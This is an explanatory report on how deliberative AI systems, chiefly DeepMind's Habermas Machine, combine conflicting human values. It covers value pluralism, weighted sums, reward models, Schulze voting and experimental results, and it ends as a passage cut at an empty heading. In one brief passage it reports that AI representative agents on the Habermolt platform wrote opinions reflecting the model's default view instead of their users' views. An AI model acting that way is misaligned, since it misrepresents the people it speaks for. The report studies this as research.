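# How AI systems combine conflicting human values, and whose values they serve

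## What is a deliberative AI, and why are conflicting values a problem for it?

A deliberative AI is a system that helps people discuss a contested question and form individual or joint judgements on it. Some summarise what thousands of residents wrote to their council, while others draft a text that a small group can accept as its shared position. Disagreements about politics or ethics often arise because people care about different things, so the builders of such a system have to settle, knowingly or not, how it handles conflicting values.

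Suppose five people in Britain disagree about lowering the voting age to 16. Each writes a paragraph in private, and an AI drafts one statement for the whole group. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar experiment, in which groups of usually five people used a system called the Habermas Machine. The voting age was among the questions they discussed.

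The five people here are fictional, but their reasons are real, and most come from a House of Lords Library briefing on lowering the voting age. A shop assistant thinks that anyone old enough to work, pay tax and join the army is old enough to vote. A retired teacher replies that other age limits have been rising, with those for buying tobacco and getting a tattoo now at 18. A father of two wants the people who will live longest with today's decisions to have a say in them. A youth worker cites Scotland and Austria, where people who got the vote at 16 or 17 went on to vote more often than people who first got it at 18 or later. An accountant wants a referendum first and suspects Labour of changing the rules for its own benefit (in 2024 it won 42% of voters aged 18 to 24, but 29% of those over 65).

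The UK voting age is still in dispute. A government bill, described in the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government's *Votes at 16* (2026), would lower it to 16 for all UK elections. Amendments in the House of Lords to the UK Parliament's *Representation of the People Bill* (2026) would keep it at 18 for House of Commons elections, set it at 17, or require a referendum within two years.

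Suppose the AI offers the group this statement: "Young people should have more say in decisions that will shape their lives. Any change to the voting age should come with better teaching about politics, and should not weaken the laws that protect under-18s." All five could probably put up with it, partly because it does not mention 16. A bolder draft would read: "The voting age should fall to 16, and schools should prepare pupils for it." Three would be delighted, but the teacher and the accountant would refuse to sign. The five paragraphs do not determine which draft is the better group statement.

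### What happens inside the system

The drafts come from a language model, a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict the next word. Given five people's opinions and asked for a statement that all five share, it will write one draft or many.

Developers rarely leave a language model in that raw state. The best-known way to train it further is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators choose which of two answers to the same request they prefer. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which scores an answer by estimating how much people would like it. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. An ordinary reward model gives each answer one score, whoever is asking, so that score combines the preferences of annotators who wanted opposite things.

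An AI mediator, meaning a deliberative AI that drafts a text meant to express what a group shares, needs finer-grained predictions. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), an essay that uses the Habermas Machine as its worked example, describes a reward model that predicts separately for each participant whether the person who wrote a given opinion would like a given statement. It should predict that the accountant would not like the bold draft. The system turns these predictions into five rankings of the drafts, then combines the rankings to choose one winner. The essay compares this last step, called aggregation, to counting the votes in an election, where different counting methods can produce different winners from the same votes.

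In *Position: AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) follow a long line of democratic theorists in distinguishing deliberation from simply counting preferences. When people deliberate, they reflect, justify their views to one another, and change their preferences along the way. This puts a deliberative AI in an odd position, because it measures what people want while taking part in a process that is supposed to change what they want. If the accountant drops the demand for a referendum after reading the AI's draft, the other four may have had the better argument, or the draft may have made the demand look eccentric by leaving it out.

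The last of the basic terms is alignment, the work of making an AI system's behaviour match what people intend or value. ("Deliberative alignment", a training method in which a model reasons about written safety rules, is a different thing from deliberative AI.)

### Conflict between people, and conflict inside one person

The shop assistant and the teacher disagree because one puts weight on matching rights to responsibilities and the other on a consistent age of adulthood. Each may feel no inner conflict about the question.

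A single person who wants 16-year-olds to have a voice and also wants to keep them safe has conflicting values. The House of Lords Library reports that Unicef, the United Nations agency for children, suggests votes at 16 could meet an ethical demand by giving a voice to those with the longest life expectancy. Unicef also warns that nobody should use a lower voting age as a reason to lower the other age limits that protect children. These positions are compatible, but the more a society treats 16-year-olds as adults to give them a voice, the harder it becomes to defend treating them as children to keep them safe.

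Value pluralism is the view that there are several genuine values, which can conflict and do not reduce to one master value. If this view is right, the father's difficulty is more than confusion, and further thought would not remove it. Some pluralists add that such values may be incommensurable, meaning that they cannot be measured on a common scale.

Conflicts between people and conflicts within a person need different treatment. A vote can produce a decision when people disagree, but it can't help the father, who has to reach a view of his own before he can vote. Most systems collect their data only after people have reached a view. Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023) are unusually explicit about this in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*. They want powerful institutions and AI systems to follow the "will of humanity", and they define a person's will, after Thomas Hobbes, as the final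 considered judgement that determines action. By that definition, people have resolved their inner conflicts before the system records their will. A good reason for this rule is that how people resolve their own doubts is their own business. But a father who is torn almost evenly and a shop assistant who has no doubts can then look the same in the data, though the father might happily accept a compromise that the shop assistant would resent.

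Some of what looks like a conflict of values is a disagreement about facts. The youth worker's argument rests on a claim about turnout, which a better study could overturn. An AI can help with such claims in a fairly uncontroversial way. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* proposes using it as an assistant that helps participants learn about the topic before they meet, drawing on vetted, balanced information. But no study can settle how many extra voters would justify a change that looks rigged to the accountant.

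### The forms deliberative AI takes

A summariser condenses what many people have written. Governments want this form most urgently because they receive more responses than they can read. The UK government runs about 600 public consultations a year, and one with 30,000 responses occupies 25 analysts for three months. Its AI unit built a tool called Consult to extract themes from responses, and tested it in 2025 on a Scottish consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures. The tool was good at finding themes and sped up the analysts' review, but it struggled to notice themes missing from its list. That weakness matters in a consultation on the voting age. If 9,000 people write about fairness and 40 write about the referendum, a list that omits the referendum will look complete to anyone who has not read those 40 responses.

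There is also no agreed test of a good summary. Reber (2025) points out in *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation* that we know much better how to evaluate a translation than a synthesis of a political debate that reflects all opinions. Grammar and syntax help us judge a translation, but judging a synthesis requires a theory of what the participants are owed. Reber complains that most platforms now using language models operate without a clear idea of the democratic principles that should guide them.

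An AI mediator goes further and writes a group statement, a text that it offers the group for approval. Enríquez and colleagues distinguish AI that generates a consensus text from AI that discovers agreement among positions people have written themselves, and they think the former risks taking the place of human deliberation. In the Habermas Machine's procedure, the group still chooses the statement by ranking drafts, criticising the winner and ranking again, but the AI writes the drafts.

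A facilitator runs the conversation. In 2021 the Chilean Senate and its partners brought 514 people together online for three days to discuss pensions and healthcare. They used a Stanford platform where an AI facilitator named Alice divided speaking time and encouraged quiet participants to join in. In principle a facilitator does not supply content or direct the outcome, so it has less need than a mediator to rank one value above another. But equal speaking time is itself a value, and a person with an unusual and complicated view may need more than an equal share.

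The newest form is the AI representative, which takes part in the discussion in place of its user. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform for these agents on the open web. Each agent interviews its user, keeps notes, and periodically joins open deliberations on which its notes seem sufficient. There it submits an opinion and ranks the candidate statements without consulting anyone. The user can later inspect and correct all of this, and a weekly email flags the action most likely to have misrepresented them. At the time of writing, the platform had 159 agents and 2,404 opinions. Opinions that agents wrote on their own resembled each other more than those written after an interview on the topic, with average similarity of 0.745 against 0.649 on a measure whose maximum is 1. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. The comparison is rough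 because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, but Low and colleagues think it suggests that agents were expressing the model's default view instead of their users' views.

How much of this do governments actually use? The fullest survey so far is the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation*, which that organisation of mostly rich democracies published in 2026 together with the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. It covers 50 cases from 22 countries and sorts them into nine uses:

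- developing information material
- "sense-making", which includes summarising
- translation
- transcription
- virtual assistance, mostly chatbots
- moderation
- facilitation
- simulation
- the design of whole participation platforms

In the OECD's survey, sense-making, virtual assistance and translation are the most widespread uses of AI in citizen participation, and most adoption is ad hoc or in pilots. The OECD collected its cases by desk research, and *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking*, the chapter that presents them, states that the findings do not generalise. The survey is therefore good evidence that these uses exist but weak evidence of how common each one is. Still, it suggests that a public body using AI to hear its citizens today is more likely to be summarising or translating what they say than asking them to sign a joint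 statement.

### Why "align it to human values" is not an instruction

Suppose the system perfectly predicts how strongly each person would agree with each of the two drafts, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The numbers are made up.

| | Shop assistant | Teacher | Father | Youth worker | Accountant | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious draft | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4.6 | 4 |
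| Bold draft | 7 | 2 | 7 | 7 | 1 | 4.8 | 1 |

A developer who tells the system to maximise average agreement gets the bold draft, as does one who holds a simple majority vote, which goes three to two. A developer who tells it to make the least satisfied person as satisfied as possible gets the cautious draft. Both scoring rules are real options. According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, a predecessor of the Habermas Machine was tried with a range of rules, from one that weighs everybody's preferences equally to one that counts only the most dissenting participant's. Each rule takes all five people's values into account, so a developer told to "align the system to human values" could pick either.

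Konya and colleagues face the same problem at the scale of all humanity. They represent the will of humanity as a table with a row for every living person. Turning that table into a single decision requires an aggregation function, they write, but they take no firm position on which one is right. This leaves a major question open, because wherever people disagree, the choice of function determines what the will of humanity is.

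The instruction does rule out whatever all five reject, such as a statement that misreports what they wrote. Much of ordinary AI safety consists of ruling out things that nearly everyone rejects. But the instruction gives no guidance when the five disagree, which is exactly when deliberative AI is supposed to be useful.

The system also has no easy neutral option. It could propose 17, but none of the five people gave a reason that supports that age, and choosing an age halfway between two positions doesn't balance the values behind them. Baroness Coffey and Baroness Fox did propose 17 in an amendment, but they did so to probe why the government had chosen 16. The system could instead leave out the age, as the cautious draft does. But if the group's statement were the only thing that could change the law, leaving out the age would keep it at 18, which is what the teacher wanted.

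So somebody has to choose, which leaves several questions for the rest of this report. One is how these systems combine values: what they measure, what rule they apply, and how each rule affects people in the minority. Another is whether a system that weighs everyone's values is aligned to any particular values, or whether weighing everyone's values is just one more moral position that a person could reasonably reject.

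The result may favour the outlook of the system's designers, meaning the people and firms who choose its data, annotators, written principles, objective and aggregation rule. Enríquez and colleagues cite sceptics who hold that algorithmic systems inevitably encode their creators' values. Enríquez and colleagues reply that AI can help citizens express and understand views without speaking on their behalf. This reply is more convincing for an AI that translates or keeps time than for one that mediates, because a mediator has to speak for five people at once.

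## Can conflicting values be weighed against one another?

If each value had a known weight, the father who wants 16-year-olds to have a voice and also wants to keep them safe could add up the two sides and choose the heavier, and an AI could do the sum for him. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin, in *Two Concepts of Liberty*, gave the best-known argument that values can't be measured on a common scale like this.

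Isaiah Berlin's "Two Concepts of Liberty" began as his inaugural lecture at Oxford in 1958. Most of it concerns political freedom, but in the final section Berlin argued against the old belief that all genuine values must be compatible in the end, so that a perfect society could enjoy liberty, equality, justice and happiness in full. He blamed that belief for a great deal of killing, since almost any sacrifice seems worth making for such a society. He saw no guarantee that values are compatible, and thought experience suggests they aren't. Justice can conflict with generosity, and public loyalties with private ones. People have to choose "between ends equally ultimate, and claims equally absolute", and pursuing one means giving up some of another.

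Berlin also claimed that human goals are not all commensurable. He wrote that to suppose one scale can grade every value is to treat a moral decision as something a slide rule could in principle work out.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) distinguishes pluralism from relativism, explaining that a pluralist need not think that all systems of values are equally true. Berlin also didn't think that liberty always outweighs other values. He pointed out that we make children go to school because we judge ignorance to be worse than the restraint it takes to prevent it. This is a fairly confident comparison between two different values, yet Berlin denied that all values share a scale, and the lecture doesn't really explain how we can make it. The Isaiah Berlin Virtual Library's *Two Concepts of Liberty* page acknowledges that readers have found parts of the text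 ambiguous or inconsistent, and they have a point here.

### Incompatible, incommensurable, incomparable

Two values are incompatible in a given case if nobody can have both in full. Incompatibility alone doesn't make them hard to measure against each other. If an ambulance can reach either three patients in one village or five in another, both options can still be measured by the number of lives saved.

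People can often compare options even when the values at stake are incommensurable, meaning that no common unit measures them. The right to vote and a clerk's free time have no common unit, yet nobody would deny a million people the vote to spare one clerk an afternoon of paperwork.

Incomparability is stronger. If two options are incomparable, neither is better, they are not equally good, and no other relation of value holds between them.

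Philosophers use terms such as "incommensurable" inconsistently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* calls two options incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, uses the same definition but also calls such cases "hard choices", which is the clearer name. Wang stresses that hardness is a relation between options, not between the values behind them. Apples and oranges differ in kind, but a shopper may still clearly prefer three apples and four oranges to five apples and two oranges.

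### The small-improvement argument

How could anyone show that two options are neither better, worse nor equal? Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, sets out the standard argument with a choice between a career in law and one in philosophy:

1. Neither career is better than the other.
2. The legal career with an extra $1,000 is better than the original legal career.
3. The improved legal career is still not better than the philosophical one.
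4. So the two original careers were not equally good. If they had been, anything better than one would also have been better than the other.

The father can run the same test. Suppose he finds lowering the voting age neither better nor worse than leaving it unchanged, and the government then promises every school one extra lesson on politics if the age is lowered. If the two options had been exactly balanced, the extra lesson would make lowering the age the better one, so if he is still as torn as before, they were not exactly balanced.

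A sceptic may say that one option is better and he just can't tell which. Chang answers with a choice between a cup of coffee and a cup of tea. You might judge that neither tastes better to you, and that a slightly more fragrant tea would beat the first tea but not the coffee. It would be odd to insist that one really does taste better to you and that you will never know which. This argument works well for drinks but less well for voting ages, because nobody has the authority over which law is better that you have over your own taste.

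Chang therefore offers a version that relies on no particular verdict. She starts with a legal career so badly paid that it is worse than the philosophical one, and raises the salary until it is better. She assumes that a single dollar can never turn a worse career into a better one. Then at some salary in between, the legal career is neither better nor worse. It can't be equally good at that salary either. If it were, 50 cents less would make it worse and 50 cents more would make it better, so a single dollar would turn a worse career into a better one.

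Many philosophers conclude that such options are incomparable. Chang thinks this goes too far. She supposes that neither Mozart nor Michelangelo was more creative than the other, and that they were not equally creative. She then imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly worse than the last in one respect, running from Michelangelo down to a hopeless one she calls Talentlessi. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so the two are comparable. A tiny change in one respect surely can't make comparable artists incomparable, so Mozart is comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo. Since neither of them is more creative and they are not equal, a fourth relation must hold between them, which Chang calls being "on a par".

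Chang accepts that the small steps do not always preserve comparability. Suppose nobody can compare your well-being with mine, and we call one situation better than another only if it is better for at least one of us and worse for neither. A situation where you score 10 and I score 9 is then incomparable with one where you score 9 and I score 10. If your 9 rises to 10, the second situation becomes better than the first, so a small change has made the two comparable. Even if the father's private dilemma is a case of parity, then, the disagreement among all five people may not be. Their options may be incomparable unless someone can say how much each person's gain is worth against another's loss.

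### Perhaps there is a scale after all

Value monists hold that only one value is fundamental, such as pleasure or the satisfaction of preferences. Many of them think that people could, at least in principle, choose by calculating how much of that value each option offers. *Value Pluralism versus Value Monism* (Blum, 2023) presents the monists' strongest argument, that rational choice seems to need a common standard. If liberty and equality have nothing more basic in common, it is hard to see what weighing them would involve.

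Pluralists reply that if weighing values were only arithmetic, it would make no sense to regret a right choice. A mayor may rightly build a road through a forest to relieve traffic and still regret the loss of the forest. Pluralists argue that the mayor would have nothing to regret if the road simply produced more of the only thing that matters. I don't think this example is decisive, since the people who lose the forest may not be the people who gain from the road, and a monist can regret that.

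Blum also describes a middle position, which Chang holds. In one example, a philosophy department must choose between a highly original candidate who knows little history and an unoriginal one who knows slightly more. Originality and historical knowledge are different values, but the first candidate plainly has more philosophical talent, and talent includes both. So even if there are several fundamental values, there can be a standard for comparing them. But naming the standard doesn't settle how much weight each value gets. The teacher and the shop assistant could agree that they both want "a good electoral law" and still disagree about everything that goes into one.

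Other critics accept that choices feel hard but deny that the options stand in any unusual relation. On one view, a correct ranking exists but we don't know it. On another, "better" is vague in the way "bald" is. For some men, "he is bald" is neither true nor false, and for some pairs of careers, "this one is better" may be neither true nor false. Chang's dollar-by-dollar argument does resemble the old puzzle about how many grains make a heap. Defenders of parity answer that a coin toss could fully settle whether a borderline man counts as bald, but not how two careers compare.

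*The case for comparability* (Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl, 2023) argues from the logic of language that hard choices of this kind cannot exist. It holds that if two things can both be more or less good, one must be at least as good as the other, just as with height. One of its arguments uses the principle that if one thing is good and another is not, the first is better. Suppose the legal career counts as good only with the extra $1,000. If the philosophical career is good, it is better than the original legal career. If it is not good, the improved legal career is better than it. Either way, one of the premises of the small-improvement argument is false. *In defense of value incomparability* (Risberg and Carlsson, 2024) disputes the arguments that start from this principle, and the debate is still open.

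A developer can do much of the work of building an AI without settling whether conflicting values can be weighed against one another, because none of these views justifies choosing specific weights, such as 0.6 for voice and 0.4 for safety. Even if a correct exchange rate between the two exists, nobody has produced it. If "better" is vague, a range of rates is acceptable, and if the options are on a par, no single rate is correct.

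### What a weighted sum assumes

Yet using such numbers is a standard way to make a machine pursue several goals. The developer scores each option on each value, multiplies each score by that value's weight, and adds up the results. Suppose lowering the voting age scores 8 for voice and 3 for protection, while keeping it at 18 scores 4 and 9. The two weights always add up to 1.

| Weight on voice | Weight on protection | Lower to 16 | Keep at 18 |
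|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 6.5 | 5.5 |

In the middle row, one point of voice is always worth one and a half points of protection, however much of either the young already have. A more elaborate formula could let that rate vary, but it would still give each option one number. Two numbers are either equal or unequal, so the system can represent a tie but not a hard choice. If the first option in the middle row gained a tenth of a point of voice, it would win by 6.06 to 6.0, whereas the father would still find the choice hard after the same small improvement.

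Wang calls this the identification problem. In self-driving cars, for example, planning software scores possible paths for safety, comfort, progress and energy use, and takes the path with the best weighted total. Engineers tune the weights in test scenarios, and according to Wang, nobody claims that the results are a defensible ethical judgement about how to distribute risk.

The main alternative, Pareto optimisation, uses no weights. It discards any option that another option matches or beats on every goal, and keeps the rest. Using this approach, researchers simulated hundreds of rules for allocating donated livers, plotted the trade-offs between total deaths and fairness across regions, and left the choice to policymakers. But two remaining options may be equally good or present a hard choice, or one may be far better than the other. Wang's extreme example is a choice between preventing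 the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. Pareto optimisation keeps both options because each offers something the other lacks.

Wang's remedy is to give the system several sets of weights, each a permissible way to balance the goals, and have it rank one option above another only when all the sets agree. With the top and bottom rows of the table as its two sets, the system would report a hard choice. An extra tenth of a point of voice would not change that, but if the first option's protection score rose from 3 to 6, it would rank higher under both sets. The system therefore passes the small-improvement test. The remedy also narrows Wang's claim that optimisers are structurally unable to identify hard choices, because the obstacle is the single score and a developer can build a system without one. Wang has not tested the idea.

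A language model can easily write that a decision is hard, but Wang argues that it is then predicting what people would say rather than weighing real options. For an AI mediator, this argument applies most directly to the reward model and whatever rule selects the winning draft.

*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) draws a broader conclusion from Berlin, criticising any method that turns human values into a fixed object, such as a reward model or a list of principles, and then optimises an AI towards it. Its argument combines three problems. Records of what people choose do not establish what they ought to choose. Plural values do not fit into one consistent scoring of outcomes. AI also changes the world it works in, so a word like "consent" may come to cover situations that the rules' writers did not foresee.

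Spizzirri argues that the usual fixes undermine one another. A developer can respect pluralism by keeping several goals separate, as Pareto optimisation does, but when the system has to act, it needs hidden weights, an arbitrary choice or a human to decide. More data about human behaviour won't show which weights are right. Written principles have the same problem, because telling a model to be helpful and harmless doesn't settle what it should do when the two conflict.

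That last point is hard to dispute, but Spizzirri goes too far in treating every weighting as arbitrary. Even if no set of weights is uniquely correct, some are clearly wrong, including any that would favour the cake. Spizzirri also accepts that fixed specifications are often adequate for limited tools under human supervision, and a mediator whose drafts people can reject is closer to such a tool than to an autonomous agent. Spizzirri acknowledges that the proposed alternative, a system whose values keep developing through its dealings with people, may not be achievable.

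Dai and Xiao (2025) take the other side of this argument but also cite Berlin. In *Embracing Contradiction*, they use his work to support keeping conflicting measures of fairness and optimising for all of them together. They argue that dropping a measure leaves the people who understand fairness that way unrepresented. This is a good reason to keep more values in the calculation, but their formula is a weighted sum, so somebody still has to decide how much each measure counts against the others.

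### Choosing without a common scale

Blum reads the early Berlin as holding that conflicts between values with no common scale, such as liberty and equality, have no rational solution, and that people can only end them by following their own preferences. Blum objects that legislatures weigh liberty against equality all the time, and that their debates would be pointless if reasons could not favour one answer. Berlin's remark about schooling also counts against that reading.

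Whether a truly hard choice can be justified depends largely on what justification requires. If the chosen option must be at least as good as every alternative, nobody can justify either side of a hard choice. If it only has to be no worse than any alternative, the father may choose either. On Chang's intermediate view, a choice can be justified if the options are on a par, but not if they are incomparable. In *Is incomparability a problem for anyone?*, Hsieh (2007) argues that even a choice between incomparable options can be justified.

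Allowing either choice when options are hard to compare can permit a foolish series of choices. Someone might leave a career in music for a hard-to-compare career in law, then leave that for a slightly worse career in music, and so on downwards, with each move looking permissible on its own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher John Broome argues that someone who chooses law over music also chooses it over any worse career in music. They can change their mind, but they have to disown the earlier choice. An AI allowed to pick either option in a hard choice would likewise need a record of its earlier choices.

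A vote can avoid the problem of scale when the conflict is between people. Each of the five ranks the drafts, and the count uses only the order, so nobody has to work out whether the shop assistant's sense of fairness is stronger than the teacher's wish for consistency. Having an equal say gives the losers a reason to accept the result, but the result doesn't show that their values weighed less.

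A ballot doesn't show whether a voter was torn or certain, and Wang finds the same weakness in the preference data that developers use to train AI. If a traveller chooses Lisbon over Barcelona, the record is the same whether they preferred Lisbon all along, picked at random, or came to prefer it after much thought.

### When the doubt is about morality itself

The father might also be unsure which moral theory is true. This differs from a hard choice because, as Wang points out, experts could be certain about every value and still agree that no precise set of weights is correct. But methods for handling moral uncertainty also have to combine considerations that may have no common scale.

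One method is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, where "choiceworthiness" means how strongly a theory favours an option. Multiply each theory's score for an option by the probability that the theory is true, add up the results, and choose the option with the highest total:

Expected choiceworthiness of A = p₁ × C₁(A) + p₂ × C₂(A) + …

Suppose the father gives a 60% probability to a theory based on political rights, which assigns 10 points to lowering the age and 0 to keeping it at 18. He gives 40% to a theory based on protecting the young, which reverses those scores. Weighted by probability, lowering the age wins by 6 to 4. But this assumes, without giving a reason, that 10 points mean the same in both theories. Doubling the protection theory's scores would leave its own ranking unchanged, but keeping the age at 18 would then win by 8 to 6.

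So the method assumes that we can compare what is at stake across theories, which is the problem of the common scale again. One response is to rescale every theory so that all of them have the same spread of scores. This stops a theory with enormous numbers from dominating the sum, but it assumes that the stakes are equal under every theory. Someone who believes that most political choices are trivial, or that some are catastrophic, has no reason to accept that assumption.

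A moral parliament replaces the sum with an imaginary assembly. The father would give 60 seats to delegates of the rights theory and 40 to delegates of the protection theory, and let them bargain and vote. The delegates need to know only what matters most to their own side, so the theories don't need a shared unit. Under simple majority rule without bargaining, the rights delegates would win every disputed vote. With bargaining, the protection delegates might give way on the voting age in return for tighter limits on gambling advertisements. The result then depends on how large a majority the parliament requires and what happens if talks fail, which the father's probabilities don't determine.

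Under Wang's proposal, the system acts only when every set of weights it considers favours the same option. This requires no probabilities, but somebody must decide which sets of weights to include. If they all give protection heavy weight, they will rarely disagree, and the system will report very few hard choices.

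## How does an AI mediator turn many opinions into one statement?

Google DeepMind named its Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher who stressed the role of communication in reaching mutual understanding. The system treats a conflict between values as an election between candidate statements, and assigns no weights to values such as voice, safety or fairness.

### From five paragraphs to one statement

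Suppose the five people who disagree about the voting age use the system without ever talking to one another. Each person first rates how much they agree with a one-line position, such as "We should lower the voting age to 16", then writes a short paragraph giving their view and the reasons for it.

The system then holds two elections, one simulated and one real, as Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) explain in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*. For the simulated election, a generative language model writes 16 candidate statements based on the five paragraphs. A personalised reward model then scores each statement for each of the five people, based on that person's paragraph, which gives 80 scores in total.

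Only the differences between one person's scores matter. If drafts A and B have scores *a* and *b*, the predicted probability that this person prefers A is:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

If the accountant's predicted scores for the two drafts are equal, the model gives each draft a 50% chance of being the one the accountant prefers. If the scores are 1.5 for the cautious draft and −0.5 for the bold one, the difference is 2, and the cautious draft's chance is about 88%.

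The system turns each person's scores into a ranking and discards the scores. It then combines the rankings with the Schulze method, which compares drafts two at a time. If a majority prefers one draft to each of the others, that draft wins. There may be no such draft. For example, nine people might prefer A to B by 7 to 2, B to C by 6 to 3, and C to A by 5 to 4. The method then compares chains of wins, rating each chain by its narrowest win. The narrowest win in the chain from A to B to C has 6 votes, while C's direct win over A has only 5, so A ranks above C. By the same reasoning, A ranks above B, so A wins.

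*Habermas Machine*, an explainer on the online forum LessWrong, gives two reasons for choosing this method: it is fairly hard to manipulate, and adding copies of a draft doesn't change the result. The second reason matters because a language model may write the same idea ten times in slightly different words. But Chooi and colleagues point out that this protection covers only drafts that every voter treats as interchangeable, so near-copies can still affect which draft wins.

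The system repeats the simulated election with new drafts until it has four winners from a total of 64 drafts. The five people read and rank only those four, and another Schulze count uses their rankings to pick the group's statement.

Each person now writes a critique of the winning statement. The generative model writes revised drafts based on the critiques, the original paragraphs and the winning statement, and the group ranks a new set of finalists. Finally, everyone chooses between the first winner and the revised one, and says again how far they agree with the original one-line position. The whole round takes about 15 minutes.

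The LessWrong explainer describes one session in which five people discussed compulsory voting. The first winning statement acknowledged that compulsory voting might have benefits but mostly opposed it. It also proposed that the government invest in raising turnout without coercion, which none of the five had suggested. The revised drafts changed only minor details. Four participants ended up agreeing that the government should not fine people for not voting. The fifth, who had stopped taking part by the critique stage, still disagreed.

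A good human mediator may also suggest a solution that nobody has thought of, but this statement was written in the group's voice, and one of its policies came from the model. The participants adopted that policy only by ranking the statement first.

### How DeepMind trained it

*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) describes the system's predecessor, which was built from Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model. The researchers wrote 152 questions about British politics, used Chinchilla to generate thousands more, and removed any that seemed likely to attract extremist or discriminatory answers. Small groups of people in the UK then wrote opinions on the questions and rated the model's draft statements from 1 to 7, both for quality and for how much they agreed with them.

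Bakker and colleagues trained the generative model further on drafts that people had rated as high in quality, whether or not the raters agreed with them. This kept the model's drafts varied in stance. They used the agreement ratings to train the reward model to find the draft that a particular group would accept.

Participants preferred the predecessor's statements to those of an ordinary prompted Chinchilla more than 70% of the time. About half the questions divided the group that discussed them, and in 41% of those rounds, everyone at least somewhat agreed with at least one of the model's statements. Participants also preferred the model's best statement to the best opinion from another member of their group 65% of the time. That last comparison favored the model, because the members had written to explain their own views rather than to unite the group.

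A statement can be popular because it reflects the group's opinions or because most people would agree with it anyway. To separate these explanations, Bakker and colleagues secretly left one or two members' opinions out of the drafting. The excluded members' agreement was 0.47 points lower on the seven-point scale, while their ratings of quality hardly differed. So the model did use what people wrote, but the difference was small, and some of the statements' appeal probably came from a sensible tone or from views the excluded members shared with the others.

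The Habermas Machine's predecessor chose the draft with the best combined score, usually the highest average. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, an essay by several of the system's builders, points out that this may reward people who exaggerate their preferences. The Habermas Machine uses rankings instead of scores, so it does not have to compare the strength of one person's preference with another's.

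DeepMind trained the Habermas Machine using responses from 2,110 people in the UK, recruited through an online research platform. Their self-reported demographics came reasonably close to those of a representative sample, except that too few were over 65. The LessWrong explainer reports that the generative model went through three rounds of training, with new participants each time. Each round used roughly 5,000 samples and kept only statements that people had rated above 5 out of 7 for quality. The reward model learned from participants' rankings of four candidate statements.

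So the reward model predicts the accountant's vote from how other people who wrote similar things ranked similar statements. The model was a small version of Chinchilla, with 1.4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). In 2024, its specialised training let it predict people's rankings significantly better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, Google's far larger general-purpose model. The gap may not be the same today, since general-purpose models have improved greatly and the researchers only prompted Gemini, without training it for this task.

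### What the experiments found

Tessler and colleagues (2024) ran experiments with 5,734 people in total. One experiment compared the AI with human mediators. According to the Taipei Times (2024), about 75 groups of six took part, and participants preferred the AI's first statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. They also found the AI's statements clearer, more informative and less biased.

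A coin toss would give 50%, so this is a modest win. The human mediators were also untrained, drawn from the same pool as the other participants, so a professional might have done better. Although people preferred the AI's writing, the AI and the human mediators raised agreement within groups by about the same amount, according to the LessWrong explainer. The AI's clearest advantage was speed, since it did in seconds what took a person several minutes.

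Agreement within groups rose by eight percentage points on average after the full procedure, which included critiques and revision. The Taipei Times equates this to four people in every 100 changing their view on a question that had split opinion evenly. That is about one person for every five groups of five. The change was small, but it seemed to depend on mediation, because disagreement did not fall in groups whose members only saw one another's opinions.

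Participants approved of the statements revised after their critiques more than the first ones, even after the researchers adjusted for the extra time and effort participants had put in. In surveys afterwards, most participants felt that they had influenced the outcome, and almost none reported unwanted pressure to adopt a particular view.

Tessler and colleagues then ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people selected to match the UK population. The topics ranged from Brexit to universal childcare. The system performed about as well as before, which suggests that the imperfect training sample didn't hurt performance much on average. The result is weaker evidence about any one part of the population, because a good overall result could hide poor performance for people over 65, for example.

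On some of the assembly's topics, opinions in separate groups shifted in the same direction. Good arguments might explain this, since they persuade people in every group, but so might a slant in the AI's statements. The GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine* (2025) summarises a talk in which Michael Henry Tessler, one of the system's creators, described the shifts as small but significant and said that views on deeply entrenched issues barely changed. It would be more worrying if an AI could change people's views on Brexit in fifteen minutes.

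The researchers tested for such a slant by looking for a link between bias in the statements and changes in participants' beliefs, and found no statistical relationship. Lopsided statements apparently did not sway participants. However, this kind of test compares more biased statements with less biased ones, so it could easily miss a slant that all of them shared.

Tessler and colleagues also compared the full Habermas Machine with versions that each lacked one part, a method known as ablation. The simulated election, in which the system predicts which of its drafts a group would like, had the largest effect on how strongly groups endorsed the statements.

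In the predecessor, by contrast, further training of the generative model raised agreement by 0.40 on the scale of the statistical analysis, while choosing among its drafts added only 0.12. The two systems chose drafts by different rules and had differently trained reward models, and either difference could explain the change. Choosing among drafts may matter less now, because a current chatbot would write much better drafts than Chinchilla did, and the choice makes less difference if all 16 drafts are good.

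### How much the minority counted

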